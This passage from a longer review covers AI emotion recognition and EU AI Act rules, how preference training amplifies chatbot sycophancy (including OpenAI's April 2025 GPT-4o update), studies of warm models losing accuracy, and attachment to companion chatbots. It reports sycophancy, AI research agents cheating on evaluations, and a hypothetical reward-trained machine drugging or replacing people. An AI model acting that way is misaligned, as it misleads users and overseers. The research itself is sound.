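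A chatbot also doesn't need the label that Picard's process ends with. If the assistant says it is sorry about the woman's mother, it has acted on an inference that she is grieving, but there may be no record of that inference for an outsider to inspect. If the assistant does store a note, such as "bereaved, behind on rent", that note could influence its replies for months after she has forgotten the conversation.

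Prégent (2026) argues in *Emotional privacy* that this kind of reading differs from how friends and colleagues interpret each other's feelings, because they do so during an exchange and can correct a wrong impression. Emotion-recognition technology treats expressions as data for a diagnosis. In Prégent's view, a violation occurs when people lose the ability to manage how easily their feelings can be read. The woman at her keyboard still has some of that ability, since she chose every word, but she can hardly know what those words reveal when combined with everything she typed last month. The argument concerns "fully functional" systems, which read emotions systematically and transparently, and current models are some way from that.

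### How accurate the readings are

To measure accuracy, researchers need to know what people actually felt, but most datasets record only what observers thought they felt. For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues collected 729 posts from 123 social media users in the United States and had the users mark every emotion they had expressed, from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Other people and five language models then labelled the same posts. The figures below are averages over the emotions on the list, and the last column combines the first two into a score with a maximum of 1.

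| Who labelled the posts | Labels that matched the writer's | Writer's labels found | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 38% | 50% | 0.40 |
| People of the same age group, gender and race as the writer | 38% | 29% | 0.32 |
| People who differed in at least two of these | 36% | 24% | 0.28 |

When the models named an emotion, they were wrong about as often as people were, but they found many more of the emotions the writers had marked. For grief and sadness, which matter a great deal in a companion app, readers from the writer's own group did as well as the models or better. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better. People also write more guardedly for the public than for a confidant.

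Picard's expectation that machines would recognise emotions at least as well as people has partly come true. The models outperformed people who were not very good at the task, and they used words and pictures instead of the bodily signals she had in mind.

Unspoken feelings are harder for models to identify. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, tested nine models from 2025 on 480 expert-written items in English and Chinese. In English, GPT-5 identified 60% of apparent emotions but only 32% of hidden ones, and no model identified more than 38% of the hidden ones. The gap was smaller in Chinese, where GPT-5 scored 67% and 58%. In one item, a senior employee dismisses a junior colleague's proposal as immature without suggesting anything better, and the colleague asks whether he has any specific suggestions. Most models interpreted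 the question as a sign of hurt, but the experts' answer was dislike or dissatisfaction. A companion app that made the same mistake would console someone who was annoyed.

The models also had to judge how serious a crisis was. The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 72% of the time in English, and four of the nine were right less than half the time. Most tended to overestimate the severity. Several gave a raised risk rating to a user who complained about stress at work but was looking forward to a holiday. All these scores measure agreement with experts about written scenarios, which is easier to establish than what a real user feels.

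The models that read emotions most accurately were not always the warmest in conversation. In English, GPT-5 had the second-highest average on the tests of recognition and reasoning but came eighth of nine when judges compared the models' conversations. Kimi-K2 came first for conversation despite a clearly lower recognition score. A user may therefore feel deeply understood by a model that reads emotions rather badly, and a model can affect people without reading them accurately.

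Many assistants now also have a voice mode. Picard thought a telephone call conveys so much more than an email because of tone of voice. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) tested how much of what tone conveys reflects the speaker's feelings. They trained a model on podcast speech labelled by listeners, then applied it to recordings of people who had rated their own feelings after speaking. The model had learned how people sound to others. Its estimates, from sound, of how calm or excited someone was scored 0.48 for agreement with listeners but 0.03 for agreement with the speakers themselves, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

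The models could more easily tell whether speakers felt good or bad. Agreement with the speakers' own ratings was about 0.3, and models that worked from the words mostly did better than the one that worked from the sound. Agreement also depended on the subject. One language model reached 0.8 when speakers talked about something that mattered greatly to them, but agreement fell to nearly zero on trivial subjects. The same model had also labelled which subjects mattered, and the researchers checked only a tenth of its labels by hand, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution. If the pattern is real, people are easiest to read when they talk about what matters most to them, and many people tell a companion app about these things.

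The longest dispute has been over reading emotions from faces. Picard's report drew on the psychologist Paul Ekman, who had linked particular facial muscle movements to particular emotions. Chowdhary, Ingber and Andalibi write in *Technical Solutions to Emotion AI's Privacy Harms* (2025) that most emotion-recognition systems still rely on a theory that reduces human feeling to six basic emotions. In 2019 Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed the research and concluded, in Greene's summary, that the difficulties in reliably inferring specific emotions from pictures of faces are insurmountable. Facial movements sometimes go with emotions, but a scowl can mean anger or concentration, and someone can be furious without scowling.

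Barrett's criticism applies less to Picard's original proposal than to the products that followed. Picard wanted a machine to learn how one person expresses emotion in circumstances it can observe. Software that judges a stranger from a short video interview has not learned how that person expresses emotion and cannot observe the circumstances.

### Whether users rejected such machines

Polls from 2019 seem to support the critics. Greene reports that 15% of Americans found it acceptable for advertisers to use facial recognition to see how people respond to public displays, although those who objected may have minded being identified more than having their reactions read. In Britain, only 4% approved of employers analysing candidates' faces for personality and mood. Researchers held focus groups with 46 people in the UK for *On manipulation by emotional AI*. Participants worried that emotion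 profiling on social media and in children's toys would covertly exploit users' weaknesses.

Critics predicted that people would reject machines that detect their emotions, and they were partly right. Many people find emotion detection unacceptable when an employer or advertiser does it for its own purposes, but they readily accept it from a program they have chosen to talk to. People use chatbots in enormous numbers and confide in them, even though an apt reply to a sad message makes it obvious that the program has detected the sadness. Polls about hypothetical uses are weak evidence, however, and the same people might feel differently about a chatbot if they saw a list of everything it had inferred.

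The concern about covert sensing has also proved partly correct. Users supply the information themselves, so no hidden sensor is needed, but they cannot see what is inferred from it.

Reynolds's hypothesis that people do worse when an adversary can read their feelings has not been tested for conversational AI. Horiuchi (2026) notes in *Governing Mental-State Inference* that none of the studies he cites on inferring mental states from phones and posts tested personalised manipulation or decisions by institutions such as employers.

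### What the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act has specific rules for emotion recognition systems, which it defines as systems intended to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. This means data about physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Under Recital 18, a system that only detects a smile does not qualify, but one that uses the smile to infer an emotion does.

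Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of annual worldwide turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. Elsewhere, emotion recognition is legal but classed as "high-risk", so it must meet extra requirements such as human oversight. Anyone who uses such a system must also tell the people it is used on, according to a commentary on *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*.

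The ban refers to AI systems that "infer emotions of a natural person" and does not mention biometric data, so it could easily include inference from text. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (2025) limit the ban to biometric data so that it matches the rest of the Act. Under the guidelines, for example, the ban covers inferring emotion from the way someone types, but not sentiment analysis of written text. The guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur points out in *Prohibited practices*, so a court could still interpret the ban more broadly. That would not extend the high-risk category or the duty to inform people, because the Act's own definition limits both to biometric data.

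For the woman writing to her landlord, this means the emotion-recognition rules do not apply to an assistant that infers her grief from her words. They would apply if it inferred her grief from the rhythm of her typing or a tremor in her voice, but the ban still would not, because she is a customer and not an employee or a student. It would be illegal for her employer to use webcams to look for unhappy staff, but as the Commission reads the ban, it does not cover searching their messages for signs of unhappiness. Data protection law would still apply, and the Act's separate ban on harmful manipulation might too.

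Rules against inferring emotion could reasonably cover only biometric data, because people cannot choose their pulse as they choose their words. A carelessly written rule against inferring emotion from text would cover every chatbot that offers condolences. Regulators can also tell fairly easily whether a product uses a camera.

Horiuchi accepts that rules based on the source of the data are clear, but objects that they are easy to avoid. He imagines an employer who rejects an applicant because a score marks them as emotionally unstable. The applicant loses the job whether the score came from a device that records brain signals or from their old posts. He would regulate any system that attributes a mental state to an identifiable person and presents the result as evidence, whatever data it used, with further duties for invasive sensors. This would cover the employer's score and the note about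 a bereaved customer, but it is less clear how an inspector would apply it to a chatbot that adapts its tone and records nothing.

Recital 44 of the Act refers to the limited reliability of emotion recognition, and *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) criticises the Act for still keeping the term as a legal category. Limited reliability is a good reason to keep the technology out of hiring, where a wrong reading can lose someone a job. It is less relevant to manipulation, which may become more effective when the reading is right.

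Engineers also often overlook the sensitivity of inferred emotions. Chowdhary and colleagues reviewed 62 papers on technical ways to protect privacy in emotion recognition and found that 39 treated the input, such as a face or a recording, as sensitive, while far fewer treated the inferred emotion that way.

The Act's emotion-recognition rules therefore exclude almost all analysis of text. A shop that wanted to know which customers were unhappy would face fewer obligations for analysing their messages than their voices, and on the evidence so far, the messages would probably give it a better answer.

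## How flattery and agreement arise and what they do

A program can flatter people without reading their feelings. In *Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997), 41 people worked with a computer on a cooperative task. One group received sincere praise from the computer, a second received praise they knew had nothing to do with how well they were doing, and a third received only generic feedback.

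The flattered group knew that the praise was empty, but they still felt better, thought they had performed better, and had a higher opinion of both the interaction and the computer than the people who got generic feedback. They responded much like the people who received sincere praise. Fogg and Nass concluded that flattery from a computer can have the same general effects as flattery from a person, and they thought this might matter a good deal to designers. The study was small and measured what people reported rather than what they did afterwards.

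Designers could therefore expect to make a program more popular by adding praise or expressions of solidarity. In *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop*, Nass and Yen describe a new version of Clippy, the animated paper clip that offered help in Microsoft Office. Nass had searched the social science literature for ways unpopular people make friends, and the most powerful he found was to create a scapegoat. His Clippy asked after each suggestion whether it had been helpful. If the user clicked "no", Clippy said that this made him really angry and suggested complaining to Microsoft.

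Fogg (1998), in *Persuasive Computers*, held that persuasive machines get their intentions from people, who might be the makers, those who give the machines to others, or users who want to change their own habits. On that view, when a computer flatters, somebody wants it to, and this was true of Clippy. Nass wrote Clippy's outburst, and users could not change its wording by clicking "no", whereas similar clicks can change what a current assistant writes.

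### How preference training rewards agreement

Preference training starts with a language model that can already answer questions. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a human rater picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second program, the reward model, to give higher scores to answers that raters are more likely to pick. The developer then adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often.

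The usual link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r_a and r_b are the rewards for answers a and b, the probability that a rater prefers a is

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b)))

Equal rewards give an even chance, and a gap of 1 gives the option with the higher reward a 73% chance. The chance depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to both rewards would not change it.

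If developers simply maximised the reward, the model could drift into strange text that happens to score well. They therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the model's answers become less like those of the original model. A number called beta sets the strength of the penalty. In the ideal solution, training multiplies the original odds of answer a against answer b by

exp((r_a − r_b) / beta)

A small beta means a weak penalty and a strong tilt towards high reward.

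Suppose a man wrongly insists that his brother owes him an apology. One answer agrees with him, and the other explains his brother's side. Raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time, so the reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.405. If the original model was equally likely to give either answer, training with a weak penalty (beta = 0.1) multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 to the tenth power, to about 58 to 1. The model now agrees with the man 98% of the time. With beta = 1, it would agree 60% of the time, matching the raters. The weak penalty unintentionally turns a mild majority preference into near-certain agreement.

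Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analysed this process in general in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard form of preference training, and sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. They proved that training increases agreement with false beliefs when agreeing answers are over-represented among the highest-rewarded answers. The effect also depends on how often the model agreed before training. If the model in the example had originally agreed with the man once in 10,000 times, it would agree about once in 175 times after training, which few users would notice.

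Training on raters' preferences can make a model agree less often even when raters usually favour agreement, because strong preferences count for more than weak ones. Suppose raters compare ten pairs of answers, each with one agreeing and one correcting answer. In nine pairs, 60% prefer the agreeing answer. In the tenth, agreement would be dangerous, and 99% prefer the correction. The average reward is then slightly lower for agreeing than for correcting, so light training would make the model agree less often. The effect of heavy training is harder to predict, since a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can come to dominate.

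To find out how often real rewards favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers per question and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward, which is a simple way to apply the same pressure as preference training. As the number of candidates grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on questions where the reward favoured agreement and less often on the others. Preference training can therefore make a model more honest on most questions and more sycophantic on a large minority.

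Raters may favour agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect the problem is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, but they did not test this.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can remove the bias toward agreement, because a choice between two answers cannot fully record why the rater made it. More data of the same kind would not help, since the bias remained in Shapira and colleagues' proofs even though they assumed unlimited data. But developers can change who does the rating or correct the reward directly, so the problem looks less permanent than the paper implies.

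### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released an update to its GPT-4o model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions. Late on Sunday the 27th, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the earlier version. According to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

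The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback probably amplified the shift, because it sometimes favours more agreeable answers. People who press these buttons are usually judging answers to their own questions, and Shapira and colleagues suspect that this arrangement produces the most sycophancy.

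OpenAI's routine tests before the release mostly looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. None of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for a while. OpenAI released the version because of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision. The company had used user approval both to train the model and to judge whether the training had worked, and was misled both times.

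This is a company's early account of its own mistake, and it cannot isolate the effect of the thumbs-up signal from that of the other changes. It is still valuable because outsiders rarely learn which rewards a developer used. The account gives no sign that anyone at OpenAI wanted a sycophantic model, and the company's published rules for its models explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Anyone who thinks manipulation requires intention would therefore have to conclude that OpenAI did not manipulate its users. Cowie's standard is stricter. He expected builders to take active steps against foreseeable abuse, and OpenAI had foreseen the risk of sycophancy but did not test for it.

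### What agreeable advice does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 widely used models endorse what a user has done or plans to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had voted against the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. Another test used descriptions of harmful or dishonest acts, such as adding a former supervisor's signature to a document. The models endorsed 47% of these, excluding answers that took no clear position.

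The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four conflicts adapted from the forum, then read a reply that endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a model the researchers had made sycophantic or critical. Everyone then rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows how the sycophantic groups differed from the critical ones on scales from 1 to 7.

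| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, discussed in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were still clear for real conflicts but smaller, perhaps because people had already made up their minds about them. When participants wrote messages to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice, perhaps partly because the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

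Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. They trusted the sycophantic model more, said they were more likely to return to it with similar questions, and often described it as objective, fair or honest. Flattery most strongly affected those who thought their adviser was objective.

Neither a warm tone nor the label made a detectable difference to how far the advice changed people's judgement of the conflict, although people thought less of a reply when they believed an AI had written it. This resembles the 1997 result, but Fogg and Nass's participants knew that the praise was automatic, whereas Cheng's knew at most that they were dealing with a machine and could still take its agreement for an honest opinion. An "AI-generated" label omits the more useful warning that the system tends to agree with whoever is asking.

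The experiments compared endorsement with criticism and had no neutral group, so they cannot show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but participants often took these as approval. In the live chats, nobody could check who had been at fault, and some participants may have been right to feel more confident. The study also measured intentions after a single conversation and did not track whether participants later apologised.

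Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little reason to reduce sycophancy because users prefer it. In Michigan Public's *Sycophantic AI flatters and suggests you are not to blame* (2026), an outside commentator says that training a model to be helpful can "accidentally" turn into people-pleasing. Cheng stresses that people build these systems deliberately and can make them less affirming. OpenAI withdrew its update within days even though early users had liked it, which suggests that public embarrassment can outweigh good ratings. But that model was blatantly sycophantic, and a less sycophantic one might have stayed in use.

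### Warmth and errors

Sycophancy can also arise without approval ratings. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real conversations between people and chatbots and had GPT-4o make the chatbots' 3,667 replies warmer. They told it to add empathy and informal language but keep the meaning and facts. They then trained five models to imitate the warmer replies and tested them on questions with known answers about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

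The warm models gave more wrong answers than the original models in every category. Their error rate was 8.6 percentage points higher on medical questions, 4.9 points higher on general knowledge, and 7.4 points higher on average. When the researchers added a sentence in which the user expressed sadness, the gap widened to 11.9 points. It narrowed to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. When the user stated a mistaken belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. In one example, a sad user says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

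The researchers tested several other explanations. They gave three of the models the same training with cold, blunt replies, and error rates ranged from 3 points higher than before to 13 points lower. So training on rewritten conversations does not by itself damage accuracy. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem. Instructing models to be warm, without further training, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

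Nobody had trained these models to agree with mistakes. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warm language in human writing often comes with tact and a reluctance to contradict, so a model that learns warm language may learn these too. Cheng's experiments found that a warm tone did not make bad advice more persuasive, so warmth seems to do harm by changing the advice itself.

The models in this study are from 2024, and companies use more elaborate training than the study did. Messages that combine sadness, a factual question and a false belief may also be rare. But small developers of companion apps often use methods similar to the study's, and people who turn to these apps are more likely than most to be sad when they write.

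Better training data may avoid the trade-off. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that warmth training also made models easier to manipulate into producing harmful material. Ibrahim's warm models had refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, so this weakness may depend on how cleverly the user asks. To address it, Cheung and Yang rewrote the users' side of the training conversations to be disagreeable and paired it with warm replies that calmed things down. These examples show a model how to be warm without giving in, which ordinary polite conversation rarely does. They report improvements in three experiments on four models.

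### Attempts to reduce sycophancy

The most direct remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues worked out the smallest penalty that stops training from making a model more sycophantic. In the example of the two brothers, it is 0.405, which cancels the raters' preference and leaves the odds even. The developer also needs a program that reliably detects agreement, which is difficult because people often imply their beliefs without stating them, and training may lead the model to kinds of agreement that the program misses. Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, though they cite a 2024 experiment in which a similar one reduced sycophancy.

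In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to search for remedies for ten alignment failures, including sycophancy. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Working in groups of five, they read the research literature, proposed training methods, tried them on small models and learned from one another's results. Each method had about 30 minutes of training time on one processor. The sycophancy tests included posts from the same Reddit forum that Cheng and colleagues used.

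One of the agents' methods uses the mathematics of preference training to reduce sycophancy. The model answers a question, and a scripted user objects, "Are you sure? I think it is ...". The model then writes two continuations, one that keeps its original answer and one that switches to the user's. Training raises the probability of the first relative to the second. The method, called direct preference optimisation, applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the language model itself, without a separate reward model, and the agent set beta to 0.1. Nobody rates the continuations, so a rater's preference for agreement cannot enter the data. Nearly all the agents' other methods for sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

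For all ten problems, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. For sycophancy, this test had users push back over several turns. The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on the seven problems the researchers had made proposals for. That comparison favoured the agents because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the researchers could not revise theirs.

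Sycophancy was hard to reduce, however. When Chen and colleagues tested which parts of their set-up mattered, the complete version closed 23% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score in one comparison and 29% in another, while the best method for deception closed 82%. The small models also scored somewhat lower on following detailed instructions, although the drops were within the margin of error.

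In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a test covering all ten problems, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. This makes it plausible that the approach works for large commercial models, though the score does not measure how much of the improvement was in sycophancy.

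The agents were also under pressure to score well, and a few cheated. One planned to add mistaken beliefs to its training data in the way a sycophancy test presents them, and to vary the wording so that this would pass as a general technique. Chen and colleagues caught 39 attempts to cheat among 1,601 methods and excluded them all from the reported results. In most of these attempts, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score.

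If the user in a sycophancy test is always wrong, a model could also score well by never changing its answer. One researcher anticipated a similar problem in a proposal for reducing deception, and added training examples in which the pressure pushed the model towards the truth. Without similar examples, training against sycophancy could produce an assistant that ignores justified corrections.

### When agreement is harmless or kind

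Much agreement is correct, and Shapira and colleagues call it sycophantic only when the user's belief is false. Cheng and colleagues accept that endorsing a user's plan may do no harm when the user has made an ordinary request for advice. Praise in a laboratory game, as in the 1997 study, does the player no harm.

Even untrue agreement can be kind. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people regularly tell white lies and soften hard truths to preserve their relationships. Suppose a man's dog has died, and he asks an assistant whether he should have gone to the vet a day sooner. It might have helped a little, but most friends would tell him that he did what he could, and it is hard to see who would benefit from a more exact answer. If the dog is still alive and he asks whether the vet can wait until Monday, he still has a decision to make, and similar reassurance might lead him to wait too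 long to save the dog.

Acknowledging someone's feelings is also different from agreeing with their conclusions. Klein's program told frustrated players that the delays must feel lousy, without endorsing anything they might do next. An assistant can tell the man in the earlier example that the quarrel sounds painful and then ask how his brother saw it. In Cheng's experiments, a warm tone did not strengthen the effect of bad advice, so there is no obvious reason for honest advice to be cold.

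The comparison with white lies has limits. A friend chooses when to tell a white lie and usually knows what depends on it. The warm models became less accurate on all kinds of questions, from trivial to medical, and made the most additional errors when the user was sad. White lies are most tempting when someone is sad, but that person may also be least able to check what they are told.

### Whether anyone foresaw it

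Fogg and Nass's claim that flattery from a computer works like flattery from a person has held up. People who receive agreeable replies from current models think better of their own conduct and of the machine, much as the participants did in 1997. Cheng's experiments lacked a neutral group, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Fogg and Nass's study doesn't explain how flattery arises in current models, because the experimenters supplied the praise themselves.

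Affective computing researchers had proposed collecting the kind of feedback that preference training uses. *Affective Computing for HCI* suggested icons that users could "hit" or "kick" to tell a computer how they felt, forerunners of the thumbs-down button. In *Designing for Affective Interactions*, Reynolds and Picard (2001) wanted to link such feedback to particular actions by the machine and ask whether each had pleased or displeased the user, so that the machine could serve the user better. Displeasure is a good guide to what needs fixing when a program freezes or hides a menu, but a much worse one when the machine gives advice, because good advice can be unwelcome.

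A clear early warning came from outside affective computing, in response to a more ambitious proposal. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) suggested building machines that recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and using that recognition to train far more intelligent machines. He wrote in *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design* that machines' behaviour should be "positively reinforced by happy humans". This is close to preference training, but with expressions of happiness as the training signal instead of explicit ratings.

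In a May 2003 message quoted in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, objected that a machine trained in this way could reach its goal by giving people a drug that made them euphoric, or by replacing them with vast numbers of tiny mannequins. The training would appear to work as long as the machine lacked the power to do such things.

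Yudkowsky's forecast was partly right. He predicted that a machine trained on signs of happiness would pursue those signs rather than happiness itself, even if its designers didn't intend it, and that early results could look reassuring, as OpenAI's user tests did. But he expected this failure in a machine powerful enough to replace humanity, and it occurred in a chatbot that told people what they wanted to hear. His example did not involve flattery.

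By 2008, Hibbard had changed his proposal and wanted machines to value people's "long-term life satisfaction". He returned to the flaw in his original idea in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard, 2012). After withdrawing its update, OpenAI similarly promised to give more weight to "long-term user satisfaction". That goal is narrower than Hibbard's, because a person can be satisfied for years with an assistant that never contradicts them.

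The closest forecast came from a reader in an online discussion of Nass and Yen's book when it was new. He suggested that engineers who adjust software to improve some measured result might be increasing emotional manipulation without realising it. The reviewer he was addressing thought this was unrealistic and that a system could do only so much manipulation unless someone built it in. The reader's forecast has held, and the GPT-4o update supports it. The works by the field's own researchers discussed here contain no such forecast. These researchers expected flattery to come from a designer who wanted it, and they regarded a pleased user as a sign that the design was working.

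## How attachment and dependence form

A compliment can work within a single conversation, but attachment takes longer to form. Klein's players used his program for a few minutes and Laura's users used Laura for a month, so the early researchers had little chance to watch attachment develop. They still wrote about it at length, and they disagreed because some thought a machine that people grew fond of could do a lot of good.

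### Warnings and hopes before 2012

In their 2005 article, Bickmore and Picard raised an objection to their own work, that relational agents might divide society further if they replaced the bonds people have, or would otherwise have had, with one another. They conceded that this "may be true", but they thought agents could also bring people together. If someone had a series of setbacks at work, for instance, their agent might tell their best friend and arrange an outing. People who find conversation difficult, such as some autistic people, could also practice with an endlessly patient agent.

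Cowie mentions Turkle's warning that people would use robots to avoid friends and family, and also the worry that friends and family would use robots to avoid their responsibilities. For example, a daughter might visit her elderly father less often once he had a robot for company.

Sparrow and Sparrow's *In the Hands of Machines* (2006) makes a similar argument about the economics of aged care. Staff accounted for 75% to 80% of running costs in Australian high-care homes, so the Sparrows expected managers to use robots to employ fewer people, whatever the designers intended. Many frail older people have regular human contact only with those who wash them, feed them or clean their rooms, so even a robot that only cleaned could leave someone lonelier.

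The Sparrows also held that anyone who feels cared for by a robot must be deceived. They considered this a harm even if the person is happy, because people want to have friends, not just to believe they have them. They doubted that such a bond would last, since no robot of the time could hold a normal adult's interest for more than a few hours. Friends and pets are engaging partly because they make inconvenient demands, but buyers of a robot companion want something they can switch off.

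The roboticist Matthias Scheutz argues in *The Inherent Dangers of Unidirectional Emotional Bonds between Humans and Social Robots*, which his laboratory lists as a 2011 book chapter, that people will become too attached to robots that cannot return the feeling, and that someone could exploit this. A hacker might take over a household robot and have it recommend products to an owner who trusts it. Empathy or guilt would normally stop a human friend from exploiting that trust.

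In 1999, Klein asked whether toys like Tamagotchis and Furbies were teaching a generation of children to use computers as confidants, and whether a toy that could soothe a crying child would discourage the child from turning to parents and other children. He also asked what would happen to adults' sense of self-control if they came to depend on machines for their emotional well-being.

But Klein also hoped that machines could relieve loneliness at a time when divorce, telecommuting and two-income families were making human attention scarce. Bickmore and Picard thought particularly of ill people who had nobody to support them. The Sparrows would have objected to comparing a machine with no support at all. In their view, asking older people whether they prefer a robot to no carer misrepresents the choice, because society could also pay for more human care. That is a fair point about care homes,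 but less so about someone who is awake and miserable at three in the morning, when there is often nobody else to talk to.

### From a question to a habit

Suppose a man who has just moved to a new city asks a chatbot how to bleed a radiator and mentions that, before the divorce, he would have asked his brother-in-law. The chatbot says it is sorry about the divorce and explains how to bleed the radiator. A week later, it asks whether the flat is warmer and whether he is settling in. He starts to tell it about his day. He can reach it at hours when he would never ring a friend, and he doesn't have to ask how it is in return.

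Dependence can form through habit. After a few months, a user may open the chatbot app without really deciding to, as people do with their phones. Dependence can also form through substitution, when the chatbot takes the place of other people without the user noticing. For example, someone who asks the chatbot about his radiator instead of asking his neighbour may never get to know the neighbour. This can happen even if he feels nothing for the chatbot.

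The best long-term survey suggests that attachment to a chatbot starts with frequent use rather than with confiding in it. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk with invented characters such as fictional heroes, therapists and romantic partners. About a year later, 439 of them answered again. Users who had made chatbots a larger part of everyday life at the start were using them more for companionship a year later and confiding in them more. Those who had confided more at the start did not go on to use chatbots more intensively. A survey cannot prove which came first, but this pattern suggests that people get into the habit of talking to chatbots and then begin to confide more.

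Much of the emotional use of AI happens outside companion apps. In a survey of 2,028 adults chosen to match the UK census, a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Most had used a general assistant such as ChatGPT, while only 5% had used a product designed for companionship.

### Liking it less and wanting it more

That survey came at the start of the most informative experiment on attachment so far, which Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) describe in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. The researchers wanted to vary how hard a model tries to befriend people, as a drug trial varies the dose. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. Kirk and colleagues trained a list of their own, a "steering vector" v, which they could add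 to the model's internal state h in any amount:

h′ = h + λv

The study tested one model, Llama 3.1, at five settings of a parameter, λ. At λ = 1, the model joked, disclosed things about itself, claimed feelings and experiences, and showed an interest in the user's life. At λ = 0 it behaved as usual, and at λ = −1 it was cold and formal. Adjusting λ controls the model's behavior more precisely than a written instruction, and users cannot easily talk the model out of it.

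Each participant talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Participants were randomly assigned a version, a topic (personal matters or British politics), and a model that either could or could not remember earlier conversations. The table shows how ratings of the relationship-seeking versions differed from those of the cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Difference in points |
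|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (no detectable effect) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Reliance on it between sessions | +2.7 |
| Comfort in disclosing personal information | +2.5 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

In the first session, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. It shrank over the month because people tired of the friendlier versions and found the cold ones more engaging. Sadness at the end of conversations rose by about two points a week, and somewhat faster with the friendlier versions, even though people felt less and less understood. Kirk and colleagues compare this with a pattern in addiction, in which someone wants a thing more while liking it less.

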